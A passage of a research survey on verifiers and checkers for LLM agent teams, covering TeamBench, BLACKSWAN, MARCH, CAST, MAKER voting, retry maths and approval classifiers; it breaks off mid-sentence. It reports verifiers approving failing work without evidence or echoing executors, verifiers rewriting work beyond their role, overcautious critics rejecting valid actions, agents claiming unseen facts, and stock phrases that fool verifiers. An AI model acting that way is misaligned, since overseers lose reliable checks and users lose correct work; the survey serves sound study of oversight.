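Only 43% of the approved submissions had passed the grader, while 95% of the rejected ones had failed it. The terminal agents' checks had the same weakness. The errors they reported were usually real, but a check that found no errors was weak evidence that the work was correct.

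GPT-5.4 Mini was the most accurate verifier and produced about half of the verdicts, which lowers the overall false accept rate. Weighting the three models equally would raise that rate to 58%. Each model served as verifier in 675 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a usable verdict in fewer than a third of its runs.

The other 942 runs had no verdict because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished turns. If all of them count as failed submissions that the verifier rejected, the false accept rate drops to 22.3%. This rate is more relevant for a system that blocks everything without explicit approval, but such a system would also have stopped nearly half of all runs because they had no verdict.

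Faults in the grader may explain some of the apparent false accepts. Kim and colleagues could confirm that some solution passes the grader for only 58 of the 90 tasks used to rank models. The grader also fails a submission that misses one minor check, although a reasonable reviewer might approve it. But the verifiers still approved 38.7% of failing submissions on a subset of 57 tasks that passed an audit, so faults in the grader can't explain most of the false accepts.

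Human verifiers did no better in a small pilot. In 11 sessions with teams of three people, the verifier approved every submission, but the submissions passed only 60% of the grader's checks on average. In another 17 sessions, one person worked with two agents and approved the work in all but one session. Half of the 17 sessions took three minutes or less. Kim and colleagues note that few participants blamed missed verification for their team's failures, whereas missed verification was common in the agent teams. But the participants surveyed may not have noticed what they had missed.

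### How the verifiers failed

The researchers found three recurring patterns in the 384 false accepts. In an optimistic verdict, the verifier approves the submission without looking at the executor's evidence. This was most common with Claude Haiku 4.5. In an echo verdict, the verifier repeats the executor's claim that the work is finished without comparing it with the requirements. This was most common with Gemini 3 Flash. In the third pattern, the verifier tries to rewrite the work instead of judging it.

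When a verifier rewrites the work it is checking, nobody reviews its changes, which defeats the purpose of a separate checker. WarAgent's secretary has the same weakness when it amends a plan after four failed exchanges. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues compared teams whose limits were only written in their prompts with teams whose limits the operating system enforced. The verifiers tried to edit code 256 times in the first group and 72 times in the second. The two groups passed almost equally often, at 42.7% and 40.5%, so success rates alone would not reveal that some verifiers were doing the executor's job.

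A verifier can also do harm by asking for unnecessary changes. In one task, an executor wrote a patch for a fault in Django, a widely used web framework. The patch would have improved the score, but the verifier asked for an unneeded safeguard, and the executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. The team scored 0.25, while a team without a verifier scored 0.33.

The verifier was valuable in another task, where the team had to repair a project written in several programming languages and only the requirements showed which of three file layouts was correct. The verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the team finished with a perfect score. A single agent with access to everything scored 0.45.

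### When a verifier lowers the score

Removing the verifier from the team raised the average partial score (the share of checks satisfied) by 5.5 points across 155 tasks. All the agents in this experiment ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the least accurate verifier of the three, so the result may not hold for other verifiers.

In the 90-task ranking, which counts only full passes, the effect of removing the verifier varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate rose from 25.6% to 27.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 37.8% to 33.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 28.9% to 1.1%. A drop that large suggests a technical problem in the runs without a verifier.

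Kim and colleagues also report that teams outperformed single agents only on the tasks where single agents did worst. They divided the 155 tasks into five equal groups by how well a single agent had done. The full team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the hardest fifth and 8.8 points higher on the next, but 6.8 to 10.1 points lower on the other three. Across all the tasks, the team scored half a point higher, which is not statistically significant.

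Their explanation is that planning helps an agent that can't get started, while a verifier disturbs work that was already nearly right. The Django case fits this, but chance probably exaggerates the pattern. A single agent's score on a task depends partly on luck, so the lowest-scoring group includes tasks where it was unlucky and the highest-scoring group includes tasks where it was lucky. If the same agent tried again, it would tend to do better on the low group and worse on the high group, even without a planner or verifier.

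The comparison between models is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the 90 tasks alone with full access and 27.8% in a team, but it also passed 27.8% alone without the full requirements. Haiku 4.5 did better alone without the full requirements (31.1%) than in a team (28.9%). Withholding information should not improve an agent's work, so something other than the lack of a team probably lowered these models' scores when they worked alone with full access.

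### Shared blind spots

A second checker helps less if its errors are correlated with the first's, meaning that the two tend to miss the same wrong solutions. Suppose two checkers each miss 39% of wrong solutions, as the terminal agents did. Only 15% get past both if the checkers' errors are independent, but 39% do if they always miss the same ones.

A checker is more likely to miss an error when the same model did the work. An agent that misunderstands a task will probably write a test that repeats the misunderstanding, so its wrong solution will pass. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that models often struggle to write tests that separate correct programs from realistic faulty ones. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, teams whose agents all used the same model failed to correct errors more often than mixed teams, which is some evidence that mixing models helps.

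Checkers can also make the same mistake because they have read the same claim. Kim and colleagues audited their grader by having Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini judge 285 runs. When the prompt included the grader's verdict, the three models agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 (a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two judges). Without the verdict, kappa fell to 0.07, so most of the apparent agreement came from the models repeating the grader. A verifier that reads "all tests pass" in the executor's message is influenced in the same way, which may explain the echo verdicts.

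Low agreement does not mean the three judges would make a good panel, since two accurate judges would agree because both would usually be right. With the verdict hidden, Gemini 3 Flash passed 53.3% of the runs, while the grader had passed 14.4%. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini passed about 10% each and matched the grader on 82% and 83% of runs, less than the 86% that a judge would have matched by failing every run without reading it.

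The audit also shows that a model's leniency can change with its role. As a verifier, Haiku 4.5 approved 72% of the submissions it judged, while the grader passed only 30% of them. As an outside judge in the audit, it was slightly stricter than the grader. The two samples contained different runs, so part of the difference may come from the work being judged.

A model might also judge its own output more leniently than another model's, which researchers call self-preference. When a model approves its own wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it favours the answer because it resembles what it would write or has made the same mistake twice. A fair test would have each model judge equally flawed work by itself and by others. TeamBench's role assignments include the necessary pairings, but Kim and colleagues break down the false accepts only by verifier, not by which model did the work.

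Checking one's own work is not always worse than separate verification, judging by the false accept rates. The terminal agents missed about 39% of their own wrong solutions in the first round of checks, while TeamBench's separate verifiers approved 49% of the failing submissions. The tasks and models differed, but so did the access to evidence, since the terminal agents could run their solutions and the verifiers could only read files and logs. A high approval rate for a model's own work is also not enough to establish self-preference, because the model may approve most work regardless of which model produced it. Gemini 3 Flash approved most of the failing submissions it judged as a verifier, and all three models had taken turns as the executor.

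## Checker designs that catch more errors

A checker that approves half of the failing work it reviews offers little protection. Researchers have tried to catch more errors by changing the question the checker answers, the information it receives, its training, or the number of checkers.

### Looking for evidence against an action

Many checkers identify the conditions an action depends on, look for evidence that supports them, and approve the action if they find it. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) argues that a wrong action can easily pass such a check. In its example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation. But one guest cancelled by message, and nothing in the check leads the agent to read the messages.

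Their system, BLACKSWAN, looks for evidence that the action is wrong. Actions that only read information run immediately. If an action would change something, the program holds it back while the model that proposed it tries to refute it. To fill in the example, suppose the bill was $120 and the invitation lists three guests besides the user, so the agent proposes to request $30 from each guest. The check then has three steps:

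1. The model predicts what the action will accomplish. Here, each of the three guests who came to dinner will receive a request for a quarter of the bill.
2. The model lists up to five specific ways in which the prediction could be false. The prompt suggests five kinds of fault: acting on the wrong records, missing some of the right ones, using a wrong value, overlooking something already in the environment, and departing from the wording of the task. Each suspicion must refer to a particular part of the action. One might be that somebody on the list of recipients did not come.
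3. The model tests every suspicion with read-only actions and confirms it, dismisses it, or defers it if no available evidence can settle it. Here, it searches the user's messages and finds the cancellation.

A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action. The agent then drafts a replacement with the new evidence in its context, and the replacement goes through the same steps. In this case, the agent drafts requests for $40 from each of the two guests who came. If the model had confirmed no suspicions, the original requests would have gone out. Deferred suspicions do not block an action.

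The model has to finish its list before it gathers any new evidence, much as scientists register their hypotheses before an experiment. Oh and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a model that raises and tests concerns at the same time tends to raise ones that look easy to resolve.

BLACKSWAN was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's requests through nine simulated apps. The benchmark's challenge set has 417 tasks, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of its automatic tests. BLACKSWAN was compared with the same agent without any check and with ACCORD, a system by Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026). ACCORD also reads from the environment before an action that would change it, but it looks for evidence that the action's assumptions hold. The table shows the share of challenge tasks completed.

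| Model | No check | ACCORD | BLACKSWAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 58.4% | 63.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

Oh and colleagues found no public code for ACCORD, so they rebuilt it from its description. Jiang and colleagues had reported a higher ACCORD score, 69.8%, which would reduce BLACKSWAN's lead in the first row from 21 points to 15. The number of worked examples in the prompt may explain the difference. With the model's reasoning mode off, extra examples raised ACCORD's score from about 55% to 69%, while BLACKSWAN's stayed within about 3 points. BLACKSWAN improved results least with GLM-5.3-Flash, which already completed most tasks without a check.

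A further experiment varied the question and the list separately. The question was either how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. The model either wrote its list in advance or formed its concerns as it went along.

| Question | List written in advance | No list |
|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

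Without a list, the choice of question made no difference, so merely telling a checker to look for faults is unlikely to help much. Writing a list helped with both questions, but it helped more when the list contained possible faults.

BLACKSWAN also rejected a larger share of the actions it checked than ACCORD did, 54.4% compared with 8.4%. ACCORD's prompt tells the model to "default to APPROVE" unless an observation confirms a violation. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, its checks never read anything from the app where the error lay, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's. Oh and colleagues do not report how many rejections were mistaken, so some of BLACKSWAN's success may come from rejecting many sound actions along with the wrong ones.

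Checking proposed actions can't reveal omissions, such as a thank-you note that the user also wanted but the agent left out. Omissions were the most common error for every agent in the study. To catch them, when the agent tries to end the task, BLACKSWAN has the model go through the user's words to find anything that remains undone. BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

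BLACKSWAN rejected the agent's attempt to finish in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. These figures don't measure the share of omissions the final check catches, because a task that succeeds thanks to the check is counted among the successful ones.

### Hiding the answer from the checker

BLACKSWAN tests an action in the same context in which the agent proposed it, so the model has already read its own reasons for the action. A checker that has seen these reasons may repeat the agent's error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, call this confirmation bias and argue that a checker that sees the answer alongside the evidence tends to judge whether the answer is coherent when it should compare it with the evidence.

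MARCH hides the answer. It is a system for answering questions from a set of documents, and it divides the work among three roles:

- The Solver reads the question and the documents and writes an answer.
- The Proposer breaks this answer into separate claims and turns each into a question with a short answer.
- The Checker receives the Proposer's questions and the documents, but neither the Solver's text nor the short answers. It answers the questions itself.

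A program then compares the two sets of answers. For the agent that read a vibration level of 1.61 and later wrote 2.46, the Proposer would ask for the machine's vibration level at that time and record 2.46 as the Solver's answer. The Checker would look for the answer in the documents without having seen 2.46. If it answered 1.61, the mismatch would expose the error.

Llama 3.1 8B plays all three roles. Li and colleagues train it with a reward of 0 if all the answers match and −1 if any differ. The Checker answers each question several times, and its most common answer replaces the correct answer that a person would otherwise have to supply. Li and colleagues focus on numbers, which models often misquote or alter when they draw on several documents. They report that training substantially reduces hallucination and makes this small model competitive with much larger commercial ones.

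That result combines the effects of hiding the answer and training the model, so it does not show how much hiding the answer alone would improve an existing checker. A match also proves only that the model reached the same answer twice. If it misreads a table the same way both times, MARCH accepts the error and training rewards it. The reward could also encourage vague answers, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to produce a mismatch. And because the Proposer bases its questions on the Solver's answer, no question covers a fact that the Solver left out.

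A secretary agent could use the same idea. When Austria-Hungary proposes to accept an alliance from Britain, the secretary's model could receive only the record of messages and the question "Which countries have requested an alliance with Austria-Hungary?" A program would then look for Britain in the reply. The model would have less to read and would not see a claim that Britain had made a request. A short, separate context works only if it contains the evidence that could contradict the action. In the dinner example, a checker that received the invitation without the messages would give the same wrong list of guests as the agent.

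### Choosing and weighing the evidence

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose that evidence. Its Universal Verifier judges the finished work of agents that operate websites, and the record of that work may contain dozens of screenshots. Older verifiers either put many screenshots into one context, which buries the important ones, or keep only the last few, which may discard them.

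The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone, before it sees what the agent did. In early versions, one model call wrote the criteria and scored the agent's work, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. After writing the list, the verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones for every criterion separately. A short context can therefore include a screenshot from any point in the task.

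A poor list of criteria can cause false rejects. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers. An early version of the verifier also required ticket information and web links, which the user had not requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With only the requested items on the list, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Criteria also have to be independent, or the agent will lose points on several of them for one early mistake.

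When the agent's account disagrees with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence. Rosset and colleagues sort the possible relationships between claims and evidence into five kinds:

| Kind | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The agent reports an improvement of 6.2%, but the page gives 2.8% | Fail |
| Fabrication | The agent states a price that appears in no screenshot | Fail |
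| Omission | The agent names the best hockey team in a conference after checking one of its two divisions | Fail |
| Supported inference from absence | The agent reports that a business has no online booking, and none of its pages shows any | Pass |
| Visual confirmation | The agent does not mention that the doctors it found are women, as the user required, but their photographs show it | Pass |

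Under this scheme, the shopping agent that stopped after 100 products made an omission, but a checker could detect this only if it had evidence that the shop sold more.

The verifier also scores the work twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores may indicate that the agent claimed something it never saw. With only one pass, the verifying model might find support for an unfounded claim in a screenshot and overlook that the agent had guessed.

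Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two older verifiers on 140 trajectories that in-house experts had labelled. They also ran the older verifiers on GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses.

| Verifier | Model | False accepts | False rejects | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
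| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The researchers attribute their verifier's advantage to its design, because a stronger model improved the older verifiers' overall agreement only modestly or even reduced it. But the stronger model accounted for most of the drop in false accepts. It also made the older verifiers falsely reject many more runs. The new design largely avoided this increase, but still rejected about a third of successful runs. The results may overstate the new verifier's performance, because its designer used these 140 trajectories to refine it.

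A second test used 106 new trajectories labeled by outside annotators. The annotators first judged each run independently, then saw the verifier's verdict and could revise their labels. The verifier's kappa was 0.63 against their final labels, and it rejected 35% of successful runs. Its kappa was 0.39 against their independent labels, and it rejected 62%. The kappa between two people judging independently was 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with one another therefore depends on labels that people gave after seeing its verdict.

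Some annotators had good reason to change their verdicts. One had accepted an agent's choice of the cheapest used Porsche because the agent had set the search filters correctly, until the verifier's output showed a cheaper car in the same results. But 31 of the 34 changed verdicts went from success to failure, and annotators who simply deferred to a strict verifier would have produced the same pattern.

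A secretary agent works before the result exists, so it can't check a final screenshot. It could still write its criteria from the user's request before reading the proposal, and treat stored records as better evidence than the agent's account. For the yoga bookings, it would note the requested week before seeing the dates the agent chose.

### Training a model to check

Designs such as BLACKSWAN change the instructions given to an existing model. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to judge actions before they take effect. The paper uses customer service tasks, where one wrong action, such as refunding the wrong purchase, can be impossible to undo.

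CAST checks each action for three kinds of failure and counts it as valid only if it has none of them. A hallucination relies on an unsupported assumption or an invented input. A domain violation breaks one of the company's rules or a requirement of the task. Wrong tool usage means choosing a tool that does not suit the situation.

To produce training examples, the researchers had Qwen3-32B attempt 500 retail tasks five times each. A group of language-model agents then judged every action and explained the verdict. One agent found the relevant rules, another found suitable tools, and others examined the three kinds of failure. These agents could use information such as the correct sequence of actions when it was available. The critic trained on their verdicts is given only the information available at the time of the action.

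The researchers trained two critics this way, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with larger models that were only prompted. Qwen3-32B proposed the actions in every case. The table shows average success rates across four kinds of customer service, both for a single attempt and for succeeding on all four attempts at a task.

| Critic | One attempt succeeds | All four attempts succeed |
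|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| CAST, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All the prompted critics made the agent worse. They objected to too many valid actions, which lengthened the conversations and caused unnecessary revisions. GPT-4.1 rejected a valid action in 46.8% of its judgments and approved one in only 24.0%, so it rejected about 66% of the valid actions it judged. The same calculation gives about 18% for the smaller CAST critic and 15% for the larger one.

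TeamBench's verifiers made the opposite error and approved too much. Because a prompted model can be too strict in one setting and too lenient in another, a developer has to measure both kinds of error on the specific task. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may judge these actions better.

The trained critics left the success rate for single attempts almost unchanged but made success more consistent. That consistency could be valuable to a company whose agent handles thousands of similar requests. But the agent still failed at least one of its four attempts on about 80% of tasks.

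Saeidi and colleagues also trained new agents on successful runs that included the critic's comments. These agents can work alone or with a critic. The table shows how often all four attempts succeeded.

| Domain | 4B agent alone | 4B agent with critic | 8B agent alone | 8B agent with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 16.5% | 9.6% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
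| Telecom | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Telehealth | 30.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |

Adding the critic never improved the smaller agent's consistency, and it helped the larger one in only two domains. Perhaps the comments had already taught the agents most of what the critic could add. The large gain in telecom amounts to three of the test's 18 tasks. All the training was on retail tasks, and it may not transfer well. The original 4B model succeeded in all four attempts on 24.0% of airline tasks, twice the share for the version trained on retail.

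More rounds of revision did not steadily improve reliability. The researchers allowed between two and five rounds after the critic objected to an action. Qwen3-32B was most consistent with three rounds, and the trained 4B agent with four. Further rounds used more tokens and gave worse results.

CAST's critics judge only the current action, but the researchers suggest that future versions could learn to describe how it affects later steps.

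### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses several answers to the same question in place of a separate checker. Its system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. MAKER completed all of them without an error, using relatively small models that did not reason at length before answering.

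MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which receives only the information it needs for that move. This keeps the context short, but one wrong move would still ruin the solution. The system therefore samples the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same alternative. If the right answer wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is more likely than the swapped one by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever its length. The same factor must therefore separate the total probabilities of a right and a wrong result, which gives

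P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle for a model that gets 99% of moves right.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | effectively zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

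Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely. Voting on complete solutions could not achieve this, because almost none would be right, so the right one would not have a majority. The method depends on dividing the task into steps small enough that the right answer is the most common one.

MAKER also discards any answer in the wrong format and asks for another. Many systems try to repair such answers, but Meyerson and colleagues argue that a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong too. Constrained decoding would remove this sign. Several answers affected by the same confusion could agree on a wrong move, and discarding them can keep them out of the vote.

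The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is always more likely than the wrong one. An average accuracy of 99% does not guarantee this. A model with that average might have a 1% chance of error on every move, or it might always make the same mistake on 1% of moves and never fail on the others. Voting almost eliminates the first kind of error but has no effect on the second. If the right answer has only a 40% chance on some move, requiring a lead of three votes reduces that chance to 23%.

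In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply voting to business tasks, and they also assume that agents' errors are independent. They work for Lyzr, a company with an interest in the approach. They calculate that a majority of five agents, each with a 5% error rate, will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. They justify the assumption by pointing to different random seeds and sampling settings, and their system also uses different models. But if every agent misreads an ambiguous instruction in the same way on 2% of tasks, adding more agents can't bring the error rate below 2%.

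Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well because the rules are fixed, each position contains everything needed for the next move, and a program can immediately tell whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle and that they chose it to study long sequences of steps. An agent's proposed emails may differ in wording but mean the same thing, so a model would have to decide which ones count as the same vote. The researchers also assume that somebody has already divided the task into steps, which is difficult for most real work.

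*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's method "stochastic redundancy", in contrast to checks whose results are certain. It excludes debate from its reliability model because debate messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. MAKER's agents vote without debating, so they can't persuade one another to abandon a correct answer.

Developers can also have several checkers vote on one proposal, but a majority vote helps little if each checker is wrong about half the time. Suppose three checkers each approve 49.4% of failing submissions, the overall rate in TeamBench, and make independent errors. A majority vote would still approve 49% of failing submissions. Requiring all three to approve would lower false accepts to 12% but raise false rejects from 6.6% to about 19%. If the checkers tended to make the same errors, even a unanimous vote would catch fewer failing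 submissions.

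## What happens after a rejection, and when checking pays

After a validator rejects a wrong action, the system still needs a correct one, so whether the check helps depends on what the system does next. If the validator rejects a correct action and the system replaces it with a wrong one, the check has done harm.

### Responses to a rejection

| Response | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
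| Revise with feedback | The agent reads the objection and makes a new proposal | The revisions never end, or they satisfy the checker without fixing the action |
| Let the checker amend | The checker writes the final version | Nobody reviews the checker's version |
| Use a safe default | The system does nothing or keeps the last approved decision | Doing nothing may be the wrong decision |
| Restart | The system discards recent work and tries again | Good work disappears along with the error |
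| Ask a person | A person approves or refuses the action | The person approves out of habit |

Revision works best when the objection gives the agent new information, as when BLACKSWAN found a dinner guest's message cancelling. Without new information, the agent and the checker may repeat themselves until they reach a limit, which was four exchanges in WarAgent and three rejections in CosmoAgent. Raising the limit doesn't reliably help, since CAST's agents did worse after three or four rounds.

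Each round also gives a wrong action another chance to pass. If a checker catches half of all wrong actions and judges each version independently, an agent that submits four wrong versions gets at least one approved 94% of the time. Some checkers are easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers that developers use to train models, reports that single symbols or stock phrases, such as those that introduce reasoning, raised the average false accept rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

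Some checkers amend the action themselves. WarAgent's secretary does this after a deadlock, and some of TeamBench's verifiers tried to. A developer can at least send the amended action back through the format and rule checks.

A default response to a rejection, such as doing nothing, is safe only if the task can stop at that point. If an agent has cancelled a traveller's flight and can't get approval for the new booking, doing nothing leaves the traveller without a ticket.

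The best response also depends on where the error began. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that builds a team of agents for each task and sorts rejections by cause. In one example, a team has to write a function that tests whether any two numbers are closer together than a threshold. One agent lists the requirements, another plans the solution, a third writes the code and a fourth checks it. Suppose the code tests for "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If the requirements specified "less than" and the coding agent ignored them, that agent tries again with feedback. If the requirements left this out, the system first reruns the agent that wrote them. If no agent on the team can fix the problem, the system redesigns part of the team.

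This sorting makes sense if the system identifies the cause correctly, because sending the programmer back with a faulty list would waste every retry. AgentHallu showed how hard it can be to identify the cause. Removing verification lowered Meta-Agent's score on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, from 82.7 to 75.6. But that experiment tested only the checks made while building the team, so it does not show how much the sorting helps.

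Asking a person can be less cautious than it seems, because people who receive many requests stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. A research vendor then had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that Anthropic built to review tool calls blocked 89% of the same commands.

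The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the comparison doesn't include a false-reject rate for the classifier. In normal use, a blocked agent looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which saves people's attention for cases where the agent is stuck.

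### The value of one check and one retry

A short calculation shows when checking an action and retrying it once improves a step. Let r be the agent's per-step reliability, d the share of wrong actions that the checker catches, f its false reject rate, and q the chance that a retry is right. The step can succeed in three ways:

- The first action is right and the checker approves it, with probability r(1 − f).
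- The first action is right, the checker rejects it, and the retry is also right, with probability rfq.
- The first action is wrong, the checker catches it, and the retry is right, with probability (1 − r)dq.

Adding these gives

P(success) = r(1 − f) + [rf + (1 − r)d]q

Suppose an agent has r = 0.95 and q = 0.95, and its checker has d = 0.5 and f = 0.1. Out of 1,000 first actions, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The checker rejects 95 of the right actions and 25 of the wrong ones, and approves the other 855 right ones. The agent retries the 120 rejected actions and gets 114 right. In total, 969 steps succeed, so reliability rises from 0.95 to 0.969. Over 50 dependent steps, the chance of finishing without an error rises from 8% to 21%.

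Without the checker, the step succeeds with probability r. The check therefore helps only if the formula gives more than r, which requires

q > rf / [rf + (1 − r)d]

The right-hand side is the share of rejections that were mistaken. In the example, that share is 95 out of 120, so q must exceed 0.79. If the same checker reviews an agent with r = 0.3, it rejects 30 right actions and 350 wrong ones out of 1,000, so q only has to exceed 0.08.

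Mistaken rejections may be one reason checkers help weak agents more than strong ones. Most of a strong agent's actions are right, so even a low false reject rate produces many mistaken rejections, and the agent has to get nearly all of those steps right a second time.

A weak agent will usually be worse at retrying too. If a retry is exactly as reliable as a first attempt, q equals r and the gain simplifies to

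gain = r(1 − r)(d − f)

The check then helps any agent, as long as the checker rejects a larger share of wrong actions than of right ones. With the same checker, the gain is 1.9 percentage points at r = 0.95, 10 points at r = 0.5 and 8.4 points at r = 0.3. At r = 0.05 the gain is only 1.9 points, because an agent that rarely gets the step right gains little from a second attempt.

Further retries add little for a strong agent. If every new attempt has the same reliability and goes through the same check, unlimited retries raise success from 96.9% to 97.2% at r = 0.95, and from 38.4% to 43.5% at r = 0.3. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests a similar prediction, which it calls verifier gain, by pairing 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers. The solver tried each problem until the verifier approved an answer, up to ten times. As expected, verifier gain predicted the actual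 improvement better with ten attempts than with three, because it assumes many retries. A developer can estimate verifier gain from a single round of checking before building the retry loop.

Measured error rates can be worse than those in the example. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model verifier that approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, 82% of this verifier's rejections would be mistaken. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, approved only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test with artificially corrupted solutions, but it rejected 39.2% of right ones. With the same agent, 88% of AceMath-7B-RM's rejections would be mistaken.

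The formula assumes that the retry is final, with no second check, and that a rejected action has not yet changed anything. The figure for 50 steps also assumes that every step has the same reliability and that the agent never repairs an earlier error.

The least realistic assumption is that q is the same for all retries. After a mistaken rejection, the agent only has to repeat what it did, while a real error may come from something it can't do. The terminal agents repaired only 49% of the errors they correctly detected. If the agent in the example gets 49% of retries right after real errors and 95% after mistaken rejections, its reliability is 0.958, barely above the 0.95 it achieves without the checker. If unjustified criticism also lowers the second figure to 80%, its reliability falls to 0.943, which is worse than having no checker.

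### A critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, observed this kind of harm in experiments. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it rated an example from a failing run as more likely to fail than one from a successful run. When it put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

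The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of it.

| Agent's model | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks in text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

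Choosing the best version for each cell favours the critic, but the critic still improved results only on ALFWorld, where the agents failed most tasks without it. With the critic, MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 points on each of the other tests.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. If p is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, then

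change in success = p × recovery − (1 − p) × disruption

They recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before using a critic. In their pilot with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, 89% of tasks failed without the critic, the recovery rate was about 12%, and the disruption rate was about 56%. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points, while the full test showed 2.8. With so few successes, the disruption rate must be based on a handful of tasks, so a pilot of this size can indicate a large loss but can't measure a small gain precisely.

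A larger critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failure. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions would add only 4 to 8 points, because the agents used corrections poorly. Their critic told the agent that it would probably fail but not what was wrong. BLACKSWAN rejected more than half of the actions it checked and still improved results considerably, perhaps because each rejection came with evidence.

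### Limiting false alarms

When a checker produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A stricter threshold raises both d and f. The choice is harder if the checker scores a run after every action, because each score is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a successful run had an independent 10% chance of an alarm at each of ten steps, 65% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm.

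Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit this overall rate with sequential hypothesis testing, a statistical method for evidence that arrives piece by piece. E-valuator starts from the assumption that the run will succeed. After step t, it measures the evidence against this assumption:

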